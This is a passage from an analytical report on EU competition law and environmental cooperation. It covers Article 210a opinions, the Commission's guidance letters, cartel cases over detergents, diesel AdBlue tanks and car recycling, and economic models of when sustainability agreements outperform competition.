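In place of the missing conditions, the legislators gave authorities a power to intervene. AGCM's *Sustainability agreements in agriculture under Article 210a(7) of EU Regulation 1308/2013*, a notice from the Italian competition authority, explains that the authority may act once the parties have concluded an agreement or put it into practice. It may do so only if the agreement risks excluding competition or undermines the objectives of the common agricultural policy. Under Article 39 TFEU, those objectives include reasonable food prices for consumers, so an authority could still object to a very large price increase. But it would have to find that the price was unreasonable, whereas under Article 101(3) the farmers would have to prove that buyers were compensated. The authority can order the parties to change or end the agreement, but only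 for the future.

Since 8 December 2023, producers have also been able to ask the Commission whether their agreement is compatible with Article 210a. The Commission must answer within four months of receiving a complete request. If it later finds that the agreement no longer meets the conditions, it must declare that the ban applies from then on. It can also change an opinion, for example if the applicant gave inaccurate information.

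The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) No 1308/2013, (EU) 2021/2115 and (EU) 2021/2116* (2026) added social aims to those that agreements may pursue. The new aims are to support small farms that rely mainly on family labour, to attract young farmers, and to improve working and safety conditions in farming and food processing. The new rules took effect on 18 August 2026, according to CSQA's *Agri-food supply chain* (2026), but producers must wait two more years before they can ask for an opinion on the new aims.

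The aim of supporting small farms departs furthest from ordinary competition law because it comes much closer to making farmers' incomes a permitted aim. The parties still need a standard that goes beyond what the law requires.

### Indicative prices for wine from southern France

The Commission issued its first opinion under Article 210a on 15 July 2025. It concerned bulk wine from the Occitanie region that met either the organic standard or Haute Valeur Environnementale (HVE), a French environmental certification for farms. The growers wanted to agree indicative prices with their buyers. The request reached the Commission on 25 March, according to Vitisphere's *Pays d’Oc to set indicative prices for its organic and HVE-certified wines* (2025), so the Commission met its four-month deadline.

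The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Accompanying the document Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) reports that France was producing far too much wine, inflation had made shoppers more sensitive to price, and few of them knew what sustainable production costs. As a result, many organic and HVE growers were earning less than conventional ones, and might go back to conventional methods or stop making wine.

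Under the agreement, the indicative price covers the cost of producing to the standard, plus a profit margin of up to 20% of that cost. Jacques Gravegeal of the Pays d'Oc wine association told Vitisphere that buyers and sellers would still set the market price. The agreement runs for two years.

The Commission's opinion was positive. Outside farming, rivals who agreed on a target price that included their profit margin would risk a finding of restriction by object, even if nobody had to charge that price. The winegrowers' price is calculated much like the German milk surcharge, since both start from production costs. Unlike the surcharge, the winegrowers' arrangement requires them to meet a demanding standard to benefit, does not bind anyone to the price, and ends after two years.

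The opinion is less useful as evidence that such agreements raise standards. Organic and HVE wine already existed, so the agreement helps preserve practices that growers might otherwise abandon. A higher price will not remove the surplus, and it could encourage growers to keep producing wine that too few people want. Under Article 101(3), the growers would probably have had to show that wine drinkers valued the standards enough to offset any price increase.

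The legislators agreed on a further exclusion for wine, which will let organisations of growers and traders issue indicative prices. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, hoped that producers with similar agreements would ask for opinions too, according to Jones Day's *EU Commission approves French winemakers sustainable cooperation agreement*.

### How firms in other industries can ask

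Other firms can ask the Commission for a guidance letter explaining how Article 101 applies to their plan. The Commission created this procedure in 2004 but had never issued a letter under the original notice by the time it was preparing a replacement, according to Agence Europe's *Call for feedback on revised antitrust informal guidance notice*.

The replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), sets two tests. The plan must raise a question that is unclear under existing law and guidance, and a public answer must be useful. To judge usefulness, the Commission considers how important the product is to the economy, how much the firms are investing, how common such agreements are or may become, and whether the plan's aims match the Commission's priorities.

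The Commission will not answer hypothetical questions. Firms can ask about a plan before carrying it out, but only once planning is well advanced, and they must include their own legal assessment. They have no right to a letter, and the notice sets no deadline for one.

According to the Dutch law firm De Brauw (2025), companies seem to have brought no sustainability plans to the Commission under the new notice for almost three years. The Commission then issued its first two letters on 9 July 2025.

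### Electric vehicles for ports

APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk shipping group, wanted to buy battery-electric straddle carriers together with other operators. A straddle carrier is a tall vehicle that lifts a container between its wheels and moves it around the terminal. Most in European ports run on diesel. According to A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*, operators hesitate to replace them because electric carriers cost more to buy and one supplier's chargers do not work with another's vehicles.

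The second problem makes it risky to move early, because an operator that buys ten electric carriers and their chargers may have to buy the next ten from the same supplier, whatever the price. If several operators agree on minimum technical specifications, they can switch suppliers more easily. If they also pool part of their future orders, manufacturers can forecast demand more reliably and may have a reason to lower the price.

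The Commission saw no concern under Article 101, mainly on three conditions:

- Each operator can still buy carriers on its own.
- The operators limit the volume they buy together.
- They exchange sensitive information only as far as the project objectively needs it.

These conditions address the usual dangers of joint purchasing. Rivals that buy nearly all their equipment together have similar costs, which makes it easier for them to charge customers similar prices. A very large buying group can also force suppliers' prices so low that suppliers stop investing. The letter is valid for five years and covers only the European Economic Area.

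### Patent licences for cars

BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial group Thyssenkrupp asked about the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, through which they want to negotiate patent licences together. The patents are standard-essential, which means that no product can comply with a technical standard without using them. A car that connects to the mobile network, for example, needs licences for patents on mobile communications. The Bundeskartellamt had already said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the group, according to Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025).

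The Commission had no concerns as long as the group meets these criteria:

- It negotiates only over standards that are not specific to the car industry.
- Its members together account for no more than 15% of total demand for licences to the patents concerned.
- Other companies in the industry can join, and negotiations are voluntary.
- Members exchange only the information that the negotiations objectively require, and nothing commercially sensitive.

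The first two criteria work together. Carmakers buy a small part of the licences for mobile standards because far more phones than cars use them, so a patent holder can refuse the group's offer and still earn money from phone makers. If a standard were used only in cars, the same companies could be most of its customers and hold the price down, which would discourage firms from developing the technology. The Commission's general guidelines use the same figure of 15% for joint purchasing. Patent holders can also break off negotiations at any time, according to the law firm Kinstellar.

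This letter is only indirectly connected with sustainability. MLex's *Car industry sees full EU antitrust guidance on patent-licensing group* (2025) notes that the Commission expected the project to help the EU reach its green and digital goals. ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2025) criticises the letter as "policy-driven" non-enforcement. It points out that most carmakers already have mobile licences through Avanci, a company that licenses many owners' patents together, and that there is hardly any litigation left for the group to prevent. The Commission found no concern under Article 101, so the carmakers did not need an exemption. If they had, they would have had to prove that the group was indispensable, and ip fray's objection would have been a strong one.

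Neither of the Commission's letters helps with measuring collective benefits, the hardest question in the 2023 guidelines. Both groups cooperate as buyers, and both projects are "open and voluntary in nature", according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*. Port operators still compete for shipping lines, and carmakers for drivers. Neither agreement removes any product or service from the market, so the Commission had no loss to customers to weigh against cleaner air.

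| | Winegrowers | Port operators | Carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they do together | Agree indicative prices with buyers | Buy equipment and set minimum specifications | Negotiate patent licences |
| Main limit | Cost plus a margin of up to 20% | A cap on joint purchases | 15% of demand for licences |
| Freedom that remains | Buyers and sellers set the actual price | Each operator can buy alone | Members and patent holders need not negotiate through the group |
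| Legal basis | Article 210a | Article 101 | Article 101 |

### What a guidance letter protects against

The letter mainly protects applicants from fines. In principle, the Commission will not fine them for anything they did in good faith reliance on it. An applicant loses this protection if the information it gave was materially wrong or the facts have since changed materially. Only applicants are protected, so rivals planning an agreement would be wise to apply together.

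Even after issuing a letter, the Commission can investigate the agreement, and it can modify or revoke the letter if the public interest requires it. It must take the letter into account in any investigation, but new facts, a complaint, a later judgment or a change in its own policy could lead it to a different view. National authorities and courts can take account of the letter but do not have to follow it, and the Court of Justice is free to decide otherwise. A shipping line that thought the port operators' agreement had raised its charges could therefore still sue the operators for damages.

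This is more than a Dutch or Greek letter offers, since the Commission can act throughout the EU, but much less than the exemptions issued before 2004, which national courts had to respect. The applicants also remain responsible for their own assessment of the law, so they probably cannot save much on legal advice.

None of the three cases concerned the safety of a technology. AI labs that asked for a letter would take a risk, because the Commission keeps the information even if a firm withdraws its request, and can use it to open an investigation. The risk is small for a common testing standard, but labs that described a joint slowdown would be giving the Commission a written account of an agreement that it might treat as a restriction by object. Labs can first discuss a request with Commission officials informally and in confidence, which seems the safer way to begin.

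## Environmental cooperation that became cartels: detergents, car emissions and car recycling

The port operators and carmakers that received guidance letters in 2025 had first described their plans to the Commission. In three other cases, firms cooperating on an environmental matter kept their arrangements secret until one firm in each case confessed. Under the Commission's leniency programme, the first cartel member to provide enough evidence pays no fine.

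| | Detergents | Car emissions | Car recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 13 April 2011 | 8 July 2021 | 1 April 2025 |
| Duration | January 2002 to March 2005 | June 2009 to October 2014 | May 2002 to September 2017 |
| Who confessed first | Henkel | Daimler | Mercedes-Benz (formerly Daimler) |
| Total fines | €315.2 million | €875.2 million | about €458 million |
| Largest fine | Procter & Gamble, €211.2 million | Volkswagen, €502.4 million | Volkswagen, €127.7 million |

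BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz took part in both car cases. They also received the favourable letter on patent licences in July 2025, three months after the recycling decision, so the Commission does not object to all cooperation between carmakers.

### Detergents: a smaller box at the same price

Concentrated washing powder does the same job with less material. Suppose a 4-kilo box costs €10 and lasts 40 washes, and a better formula needs only 3 kilos for the same number. If the maker saves €1 a box on ingredients, cardboard and transport, it can cut the price to €9.50 and still earn more on each box. Its rivals must follow or lose customers, so shoppers get part of the saving.

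Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel, the leading detergent producers in Europe, formed a price-fixing cartel while their trade association was running a programme to make detergents less harmful to the environment. Business Recorder's *Unilever, P&G fined 315 million euros for price fixing* (2011) reports that Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, said the cartel grew out of talks on this programme. Arab News (2011) reports that the talks were about reducing packaging.

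The Commission's settlement decision shows how the cooperation changed:

1. Through the association, the makers worked on reducing the weight of powder and packaging. This was lawful.
2. The three companies agreed not to lower the price of a pack when they made it lighter. Lawful cooperation ended here, because the programme needed lighter packs but did not need a common policy on what to charge for them.
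3. They reduced the number of washes in a pack and kept the price. If a €10 box lasts for 36 washes instead of 40, each wash costs almost 28 cents instead of 25.
4. They ruled out certain promotions while shops were switching to the new packs, so that none of them could use the change to win customers.
5. Late in 2004 they agreed to raise some prices directly.

They also exchanged sensitive information about prices. The arrangement covered Germany, Belgium, Spain, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Portugal (Agence Europe, *Procter & Gamble and Unilever are fined*, 2011).

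The detergent makers may really have worried about moving first, since shoppers might think a smaller box was worse value than a larger one at the same price. They could have solved this by agreeing on a date for the switch, with each company still setting its own price. In an example in the Commission's 2023 guidelines, cereal makers do roughly this, and their prices fall because they haven't agreed to keep the saving.

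Henkel paid no fine for its part in the cartel. Lexgo's *Procter & Gamble and two of its competitors* reports that Procter & Gamble received a 25% reduction in its fine and Unilever 50% for cooperating with the investigation, and that both received a further 10% for settling. Unilever still paid €104 million.

### Car emissions: an agreement about tank sizes

The detergent case was fairly easy to decide, because fixing prices is a restriction of competition by object whatever the context. The car emissions case was less straightforward, because the Commission punished companies that had not discussed prices, costs or quantities.

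Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. The car carries the AdBlue in a separate tank that has to be refilled. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

The infringement began at a meeting on 25 June 2009, according to the Polish text of the European Commission's official summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021). Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) agreed to use small tanks in Europe with a range of 10,000 kilometres, which meant 8 to 10 litres for most makers.

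Tank size and the distance between refills together determine how much AdBlue a car can use. A 10-litre tank that lasts 10,000 kilometres allows 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. A maker that wanted to use 1.5 litres to clean the exhaust better would have needed a 15-litre tank, or its customers would have had to refill after about 6,700 kilometres. The companies knew that more AdBlue would let some models clean better than the law required in some real driving conditions. They also signalled to each other that they would not try to do better than the standards in force.

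The carmakers never fully carried out the agreement. They did not introduce a uniform tank, and their actual tanks stayed much larger than those they had discussed. At a meeting on 1 October 2014 they acknowledged that they would not agree on a common size, and the Commission treated that as the end of the infringement.

Their failure did not help them, because the Commission classified the conduct as a restriction by object. As Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) explains, a restriction of this kind can be illegal even if it is never put into practice, and Article 101(1) expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. Such agreements do harm because a carmaker has less reason to improve its own diesel once it has been told that a rival will not launch a cleaner one.

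Small tanks made cars lighter, which cut fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, and left more room for other parts. But each company could have chosen a small tank on its own, so the companies would have struggled to prove that an agreement was indispensable.

The Commission calculated the fines as it would for an ordinary cartel. It took 16% of one year's sales of new diesel cars with SCR, multiplied it by the 5.27 years the infringement lasted, and added another 16% of those sales as a deterrent, which comes to slightly more than a full year's sales. The Commission then took off 20% because it had never before fined a cartel solely for limiting technical development or the other matters listed in Article 101(1)(b). BMW paid €372.8 million. Daimler would have paid €727 million if it had not confessed, according to Autocar Professional's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions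 tech*.

In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group described its fault as "excessive transparency" about tank sizes, ranges and AdBlue consumption. It complained that the Commission had applied the standards for classic cartels to a new kind of case, and stressed that the Commission had dropped most of its original charges. In 2019 the Commission had accused the companies of holding back SCR from 2006 onwards and of colluding over particle filters for petrol cars.

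BMW's argument about novelty has some merit. All three groups admitted the infringement and settled, so the EU courts did not decide whether this kind of agreement belongs in a category that judges interpret narrowly. The Commission's classification would probably survive in court, but its decision carries less authority than a judgment.

The case is also separate from the scandal over software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, though the two are easy to confuse. CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* notes that the Commission did not determine whether the cars met the legal limits. The manufacturers' collusion would have been illegal even if every car had met them.

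### What the carmakers were allowed to discuss

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about the rest of their cooperation on SCR. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), lists eight subjects that the department saw no reason to investigate further.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department had no objection |
|---|---|
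| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each maker adapted it to its own cars, and it did not seem to make cleaning less effective |
| Concentrated joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardised the filler neck of the tank | Drivers can use any bottle or pump |
| Wrote joint specifications for SCR parts | They set minimum quality requirements, and each maker could demand more |
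| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can supply one product for all these diesel cars |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Customers were unlikely to choose a car for its warning light |
| Discussed a refill network | Drivers need one, and the makers could share demand data only as anonymous totals |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | They could try to influence legislators but not use the talks to coordinate on the market |

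The companies could therefore cooperate on nearly everything around the cleaning system, as long as each decided for itself how well its cars would clean their exhaust. Under the last item, rivals may lobby together for a stricter or looser law, but they cannot act as if it had already been passed.

The letter is a useful guide, but it is not a Commission decision. It gives the department's view of one set of facts.

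### Car recycling: an agreement to keep quiet

Recycling a worn-out car involves draining the fluids, removing usable parts and shredding the rest. An EU directive of 2000 entitled the last owner to hand the car in free of charge and made manufacturers bear the cost where necessary. It also required them to tell buyers how recyclable new cars were.

The Commission's press release of April 2025, reproduced in Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*, describes two agreements. In the first, which the carmakers called the "Zero-Treatment-Cost" strategy, they agreed not to pay dismantlers for recycling cars, on the grounds that recycling was already profitable enough. In the second, they agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, recovered or reused, or how much recycled material went into new cars.

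The manufacturers' agreement not to pay dismantlers was a buyers' cartel. If the scrap and parts from a car are worth €150 and dismantling costs €120, a dismantler will take the car for free. If metal prices fall and the car is worth €90, the dismantler loses €30 and will ask the manufacturer for a fee. Normally the dismantler could press one manufacturer by pointing out that another pays, but here the manufacturers had all agreed to refuse.

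The agreement on advertising is more unusual. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined many of the same companies for the same practice, and its *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) quotes their minutes and emails at length.

The law required that at least 85% of a car be recyclable and 95% recoverable, a measure that also counts material burned for energy. In May 2002 a participant reminded a meeting of the European carmakers' association, ACEA, that the industry had agreed recycling was "no competitive issue". A note from the same period advised makers with higher figures to recalculate them to around 85% and 95%. In 2007 the makers wrote down their position in an "ELV Charta" (ELV means end-of-life vehicle), which called on them to avoid a "competitive race" in publishing such data.

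The carmakers also checked on each other. In 2011, after Nissan had advertised its electric Leaf as 99% recyclable, ACEA's recycling group reaffirmed that the legal targets "are the maximums we will declare". A year later Jaguar Land Rover reported a claim of about 95% in another maker's brochure to that company and ACEA, and was told it was a translation error that would be corrected. ACEA did not formally approve the charter in 2010, on the grounds that it might "create problems in the context of antitrust considerations".

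A Ford employee told the investigators that in theory nearly all of any car can be recycled, so high figures could mislead customers. An Opel employee feared that competing claims would end with somebody announcing more than 100%. These are fair worries about advertising, but a common method of measurement would have addressed them. The makers instead agreed to all report the same result. A Jaguar Land Rover employee said that the companies avoided publishing the share of recycled material because legislators might use the numbers to set quotas.

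The Opel employee also thought that customers cared little about recyclability. If so, carmakers would have had little to fear from a rival's advertisement and little reason to police brochures for fifteen years.

Neither authority had to show that buyers chose differently. The CMA made no finding about effects, according to its *Car industry settles competition law case*. The Commission said the carmakers aimed to stop consumers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which could reduce the pressure on companies to do more than the law required. The Commission reduced Renault's fine because Renault had explicitly asked to be allowed to keep advertising its use of recycled material.

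The Commission fined ACEA €500,000 for organising meetings and contacts. The amount was small because the Commission had already fined ACEA's members individually. Mercedes-Benz avoided a fine of around €35 million by revealing the cartel in 2019.

On the day of the fines, the Commission also proposed giving carmakers more flexibility in meeting their carbon dioxide targets, which Euronews (2025) described as watering down the standards. The two actions are consistent because legislators, who answer to voters, can decide that an industry should do less for the environment, but companies that privately agree to do so are running a cartel.

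### A shared minimum and a shared ceiling

Rivals can agree on a minimum that any of them may exceed or a ceiling that none of them may exceed, and the figure can be the same in both cases. Legislators set the 85% target as a minimum, but the carmakers made it a ceiling by agreeing to claim nothing higher.

| Agreement | What the firms agreed | Could a member do better? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
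| Washing machines, 1997 | To drop most models below class C | Yes | Exempted |
| Specifications for SCR parts | Minimum quality | Yes | No further investigation |
| AdBlue tanks | Small tanks, and no effort to beat the legal standard | No | Fined |
| Recycling claims | To advertise no more than the legal minimum | No | Fined |

Under Article 101(3), firms that agree on a minimum environmental standard may be able to show a benefit, such as lower electricity use, to set against the harm to buyers who lose the cheapest products. Firms that agree on a ceiling on environmental effort usually have no such benefit to show. The practitioners' guide Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) makes a similar point about the diesel case. The Commission did not object to the environmental aim, but it did object to the agreement not to go beyond the legal minimum, which also worked against the EU's environmental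 goals.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines reflect this distinction by limiting the soft safe harbour to standards that participants remain free to exceed. A minimum standard is not always lawful, however. The washing machine phase-out still needed an exemption, and the detergent makers' programme to use less powder did not protect their agreements on prices.

It may not be clear from the documents which kind of agreement the firms have, so it helps to look at what happens when one member does more than the others. Washing machine makers later sold machines better than class A and agreed on a label for them. When Nissan advertised a better figure than its rivals, they treated this as a problem to be dealt with.

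An agreement not to advertise better environmental performance can have the same effect as an agreement to limit it, even if the products differ. A carmaker that has agreed not to tell customers its car is easier to recycle has less reason to design one that is. AI labs that agreed not to publish safety results better than a set level would face the same objection, however responsible their reasons sounded.

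A joint slowdown is harder to classify. If labs agreed to wait 90 days before releasing a stronger model, they could describe the wait as a minimum period for safety work, which any lab may extend. But the agreement would also limit how fast each lab could release better technology, and the Commission fined the carmakers €875 million for that kind of limit.

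## Whether agreements deliver more than competition does

The diesel carmakers gave each other less reason to build cleaner cars by agreeing not to beat the legal limits on exhaust emissions. Supporters of sustainability agreements worry instead that a firm that goes green before its rivals will be at a competitive disadvantage. Either can happen, depending on the market, and economists have tried to work out when each does.

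### The case for moving together

Suppose a cleaner dye adds 50 cents to the cost of a €10 T-shirt. A brand that switches alone and charges €10.50 will lose shoppers to brands that still charge €10. The Dutch supermarkets cited this first-mover disadvantage in the chicken case. Oxera's *When to give the green light to green agreements* (2021) explains that it arises when rivals do not follow and customers do not fully value the greener product. If every brand switches on the same day, shoppers have no cheaper shirt to turn to.

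*Climate change, sustainability, and competition law* (Holmes, 2020) gives the example of Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen, which together accepted stricter exhaust standards in the United States. Any one of them would probably have been at a cost disadvantage if it had acted alone. The paper also cites a 2019 study of the British grocery trade, which found that firms would not act alone on sustainability for fear of losing out to competitors. This finding is fairly weak evidence, because firms that would like permission to coordinate have a reason to say they would not act alone.

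In CeCo's *Competition Law and Sustainability* (2026), Holmes gives several reasons why shoppers may not reward the greener firm. They may not know which product is greener, or may distrust the claim. They may see no point in paying more if their neighbours do not, and they tend to underestimate distant harm. Some firms do sell greener products at a profit, but Holmes argues that this does not solve the problem if those products remain a niche.

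Maurits Dolmans, a competition lawyer at Cleary Gottlieb, accepts that competition works where enough customers will pay for cleaner products. In *Sustainability agreements and antitrust* (2021), he argues that authorities should allow cooperation in the many markets where customers cannot or will not pay, because cooperation spreads the costs and reduces emissions faster.

### A model with two firms

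In *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) model two firms whose buyers do value greener products. The firms first choose how much to invest in sustainability and then how much to sell. They may compete at both stages, or agree on investment, on output or on both.

A made-up example with two jacket makers illustrates the equations. The most eager buyer would pay €100 more for an ordinary jacket than it costs to make. Each extra thousand jackets a firm sells lowers its own price by €1 and its rival's by 50 cents. A firm can raise the amount buyers will pay for each of its jackets by investing in sustainability. Raising it by €10 costs the firm €100,000, by €20 costs €400,000 and by €30 costs €900,000.

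If one firm makes its jackets worth €1 more to buyers, it sells about 533 more and its rival sells about 133 fewer. A firm deciding alone ignores its rival's loss and keeps investing until its jackets are worth about €27 more. Two firms deciding together stop at about €19, because the rival's loss reduces their joint profit.

| What the firms agree on | Added value per jacket | Jackets sold per firm | Price above production cost |
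|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €27 | 50,800 | €51 |
| Investment | €19 | 47,600 | €48 |
| Output | €33 | 44,400 | €67 |
| Investment and output | €20 | 40,000 | €60 |

Agreeing on investment raises each firm's profit from about €1.85 million to €1.90 million, but the jackets become less sustainable and buyers buy fewer of them. Agreeing on output makes the jackets more sustainable, because high margins lead the firms to compete harder for customers by offering greener jackets. But buyers in this example pay €16 more for €6 of extra value. Schinkel and Spiegel find that buyers can gain from such a cartel only if the products are close substitutes and investment is cheap.

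This is awkward for competition authorities, which are more willing to accept agreements on sustainability than agreements on output or price. The fair share condition does not solve the problem. If the jacket makers agree on investment but must leave buyers no worse off, they have to invest the same €27 as without an agreement. If they agree on output under the same condition, they invest slightly less, about €25.

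Schinkel and Leonard Treuren describe an extension of the model in *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). In the extended model, sustainability agreements still reduced effort when firms cared about sustainability for its own sake, when they competed on price, and when the agreement left some competition in place. They also found that any agreement profitable enough for firms to propose made consumers worse off.

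One objection to counting benefits to people who do not buy the product is that an authority can then demand less in return for permission. Suppose an agreement costs buyers €10 million, and each step towards a greener product is worth €2 million to buyers and €10 million to society, buyers included. If only the buyers' gains count, the firms must take five steps to offset the cost, but if everyone's gains count, one step is enough. In slides for a talk, Schinkel (2023) described this effect as the "green coating" becoming thinner.

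The €19 in the jacket example has an effect only as a ceiling, because either maker would go back to €27 if it were free to. The model therefore describes the diesel cartel much better than the washing machine agreement, which set a minimum. The jacket makers could agree on a minimum of €35, but both would earn less than under competition, so they would not propose it. The washing machine makers did propose a minimum, perhaps because they gained something that the basic model leaves out, or because their minimum was little higher than what competition would soon have produced.

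### When the result reverses

A firm that becomes greener may also help its rivals, an effect economists call a spillover. Schinkel and Spiegel mention that shoppers may hear that an industry has cleaned up without knowing which firms did so, and that campaigners may then leave the whole industry alone. Dolmans adds that firms can share the risks of developing a clean technology and lower its cost by using it on a larger scale.

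Suppose that when one jacket maker adds value to its jackets, its rival's jackets gain half as much. An extra €1 of value now raises the rival's sales by about 133 jackets instead of lowering them. A firm deciding alone ignores its rival's gain and invests too little, while two firms deciding together take it into account.

| Share of the added value that spills over | Added value if the firms compete | Added value if they agree on investment |
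|---|---|---|
| None | €27.12 | €19.05 |
| A quarter | €26.67 | €26.67 |
| Half | €25.93 | €37.50 |

The break-even share rises as products compete more closely, because a firm then takes more customers from its rival by improving its own product. It is a quarter for these jackets and would approach half for nearly identical products.

The cost of going green is not enough to support the first-mover argument, since the jacket makers pay for their improvements and still compete to make them. A joint move achieves more than competition when much of the benefit goes to rivals, or when buyers would not pay for the improvement. But in the T-shirt example, where buyers will not pay voluntarily, the brands can recover the 50 cents only by all charging more. Such an agreement could clean up the rivers near the dye works, but giving buyers a fair share of the benefit would be difficult.

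Dolmans criticises the economists for assuming, among other things, that consumers will pay whatever it takes to avoid climate damage. Schinkel and Treuren assume only that buyers will pay something, so this criticism goes too far. Dolmans's point about spillovers is stronger, and Schinkel and Spiegel had already acknowledged that large spillovers reverse their result. The two sides therefore disagree less about the theory than about how common large spillovers are, which nobody seems to have measured across industries.

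### Evidence from car patents

Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, tested whether competition and environmentally minded buyers together push firms towards cleaner technology. They compared patents filed by 7,060 firms in the car industry in 1998–2002 with those from 2008–2012. Clean patents covered electric and hydrogen cars and related technology such as batteries, and dirty patents covered the internal combustion engine.

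The study measured attitudes using surveys from 25 countries that asked whether people would accept higher taxes, higher prices or a lower income for the sake of the environment. It measured competition by estimating how far prices exceeded costs, since thin margins suggest strong competition. For each firm, it gave more weight to countries where the firm had filed more patents in the past, as a rough guide to where the firm sold its products. It then tested whether firms whose markets had become greener or more competitive had moved further towards clean patents, after allowing for changes in fuel prices, environmental policy and national income.

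Clean patents grew 16% more than dirty ones where buyers' attitudes became greener by one standard deviation, and 20% more where competition was also one standard deviation stronger. Competition on its own had no clear effect.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that a realistic increase in both green attitudes and competition would raise the clean share of patents by 5.4 percentage points, about as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices worldwide would. Greener attitudes account for nearly all of that estimated increase. Over the decade they studied, the clean share rose by almost 35 points, which they attribute almost entirely to higher fuel prices and stricter environmental policy.

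These findings support Schinkel and Treuren on one important point, that competition helps when buyers care about the environment. They give less support to broader claims, such as the EU antitrust chief's remark that competition in AI reduces risk. Aghion and colleagues did not study agreements. Their theory contradicts Schinkel and Spiegel's about price cartels, since it predicts that firms that collude on price have less reason to develop cleaner products. Competition can also harm the environment directly, because lower prices lead people to buy more.

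Schinkel and Treuren say that the wider evidence links competition with more responsible conduct, whereas Aghion and colleagues call the earlier findings mixed.

### Whether agreements delay regulation

In *Green antitrust* (2021), Schinkel and Treuren argue that permitting agreements gives governments a "further excuse to shun their responsibility for designing proper regulation". A minister can point to the industry's promise instead of passing an unpopular law. *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024), the published version of their model, adds that buyers and firms together are always better off under a mandatory standard, with firms still competing, than under an agreement on output.

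The European washing machine makers' commitments ran from 1997 to 2008, and binding limits applied only from 2011. Nobody can say whether a law would have come sooner without them. The Dutch coal case fits the economists' argument better, because the government began to prepare efficiency rules once the companies could not use their agreement.

Holmes and Dolmans reply that regulation leaves gaps. Holmes says that it applies only within borders and arrives slowly or not at all, but concedes that a proper global carbon price would leave little for competition policy to do. Dolmans points out that the price of an EU carbon allowance had risen from €25 to more than €60 a tonne by 2021 but was still below the cost of the damage a tonne of emissions does. The EU's scheme also covers only some greenhouse gases and a fraction of the world economy.

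Holmes gives a British example. The government wanted supermarkets to agree to cut the use of single-use carrier bags, but after receiving advice from the competition authority, it merely asked them to encourage customers to use fewer. This achieved little, and in 2015 a law imposed a charge of 5 pence a bag. Holmes wonders whether an agreement would have brought the benefits years earlier, but admits to not knowing what the authority advised. But a law was possible too, and it covered shops that might never have joined an agreement.

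Even Schinkel and Spiegel accept that governments may lack the information to design good rules. But firms that have this information can share it with legislators, as the refrigerator makers did when they asked for binding limits. The case for self-regulation is stronger where no legislator has power over all the firms.

### What cleared agreements have achieved

Very few studies measure the results of agreements that authorities have cleared, and none from 2024 to 2026 seems to compare a cleared European agreement with what competition would have produced. The washing machine makers reported large energy savings without such a comparison, and the ACM's follow-up study of Dutch chicken concerned an agreement that never took effect. Sales figures for Initiative Tierwohl show how widely shops sell its meat, but not how much the agreement has improved the animals' lives.

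Under Brazil's Soy Moratorium, soy traders agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. Holmes reports that over about 20 years deforestation in the relevant area fell by 69%, while soy production in the Amazon rose by 344% and prices remained stable. These figures suggest that an agreement can protect a forest without restricting output, but they do not separate the moratorium's effect from that of government action against illegal clearing. Brazil's competition authority later challenged the moratorium, but Holmes attributes its collapse to other, politically driven reasons.

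Holmes gives competition authorities 69 out of 100 for their progress on sustainability, but this grade is for how they apply the law. A study of what the agreements achieve would need a comparison, for example with a neighbouring country where the same industry had no agreement.

### The conditions for each side to be right

| | An agreement can deliver more if | Competition delivers more if |
|---|---|---|
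| Buyers | They will pay for little or none of the improvement | They will pay for a good part of it |
| Spillovers | One firm's improvement also helps its rivals | One firm's improvement mainly takes customers from its rivals |
| The promise | The firms set a minimum above what each would do alone | The firms would set a level that none may exceed |
| The motive | The firms gain from the improvement itself | The firms would gain from higher prices or lower spending |
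| The law | Legislators cannot act in time or cannot reach every firm | Legislators can set a standard for every seller |

An agreement needs more than one of these conditions to hold. For example, if buyers will not pay for an improvement and there are no spillovers, firms have little reason to propose a genuine one, so an authority should ask what else they expect to gain.

Much of the evidence would come from the firms themselves. Dolmans suggests looking at their internal statements and at whether they publish the agreement and discuss it with outsiders. The diesel carmakers' willingness to discuss tank sizes in secret was a bad sign on both counts. Sales records are probably more reliable, because they show whether a firm lost customers when it adopted greener practices on its own.

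Schinkel would ask whether the industry is really stuck, whether the agreement would change that, and whether the industry would revert once the agreement ended. Colangelo notes that coordination may be needed only at the start, to stop some firms from free-riding on what others spend to promote a sustainable product. If so, the agreement should have an end date.

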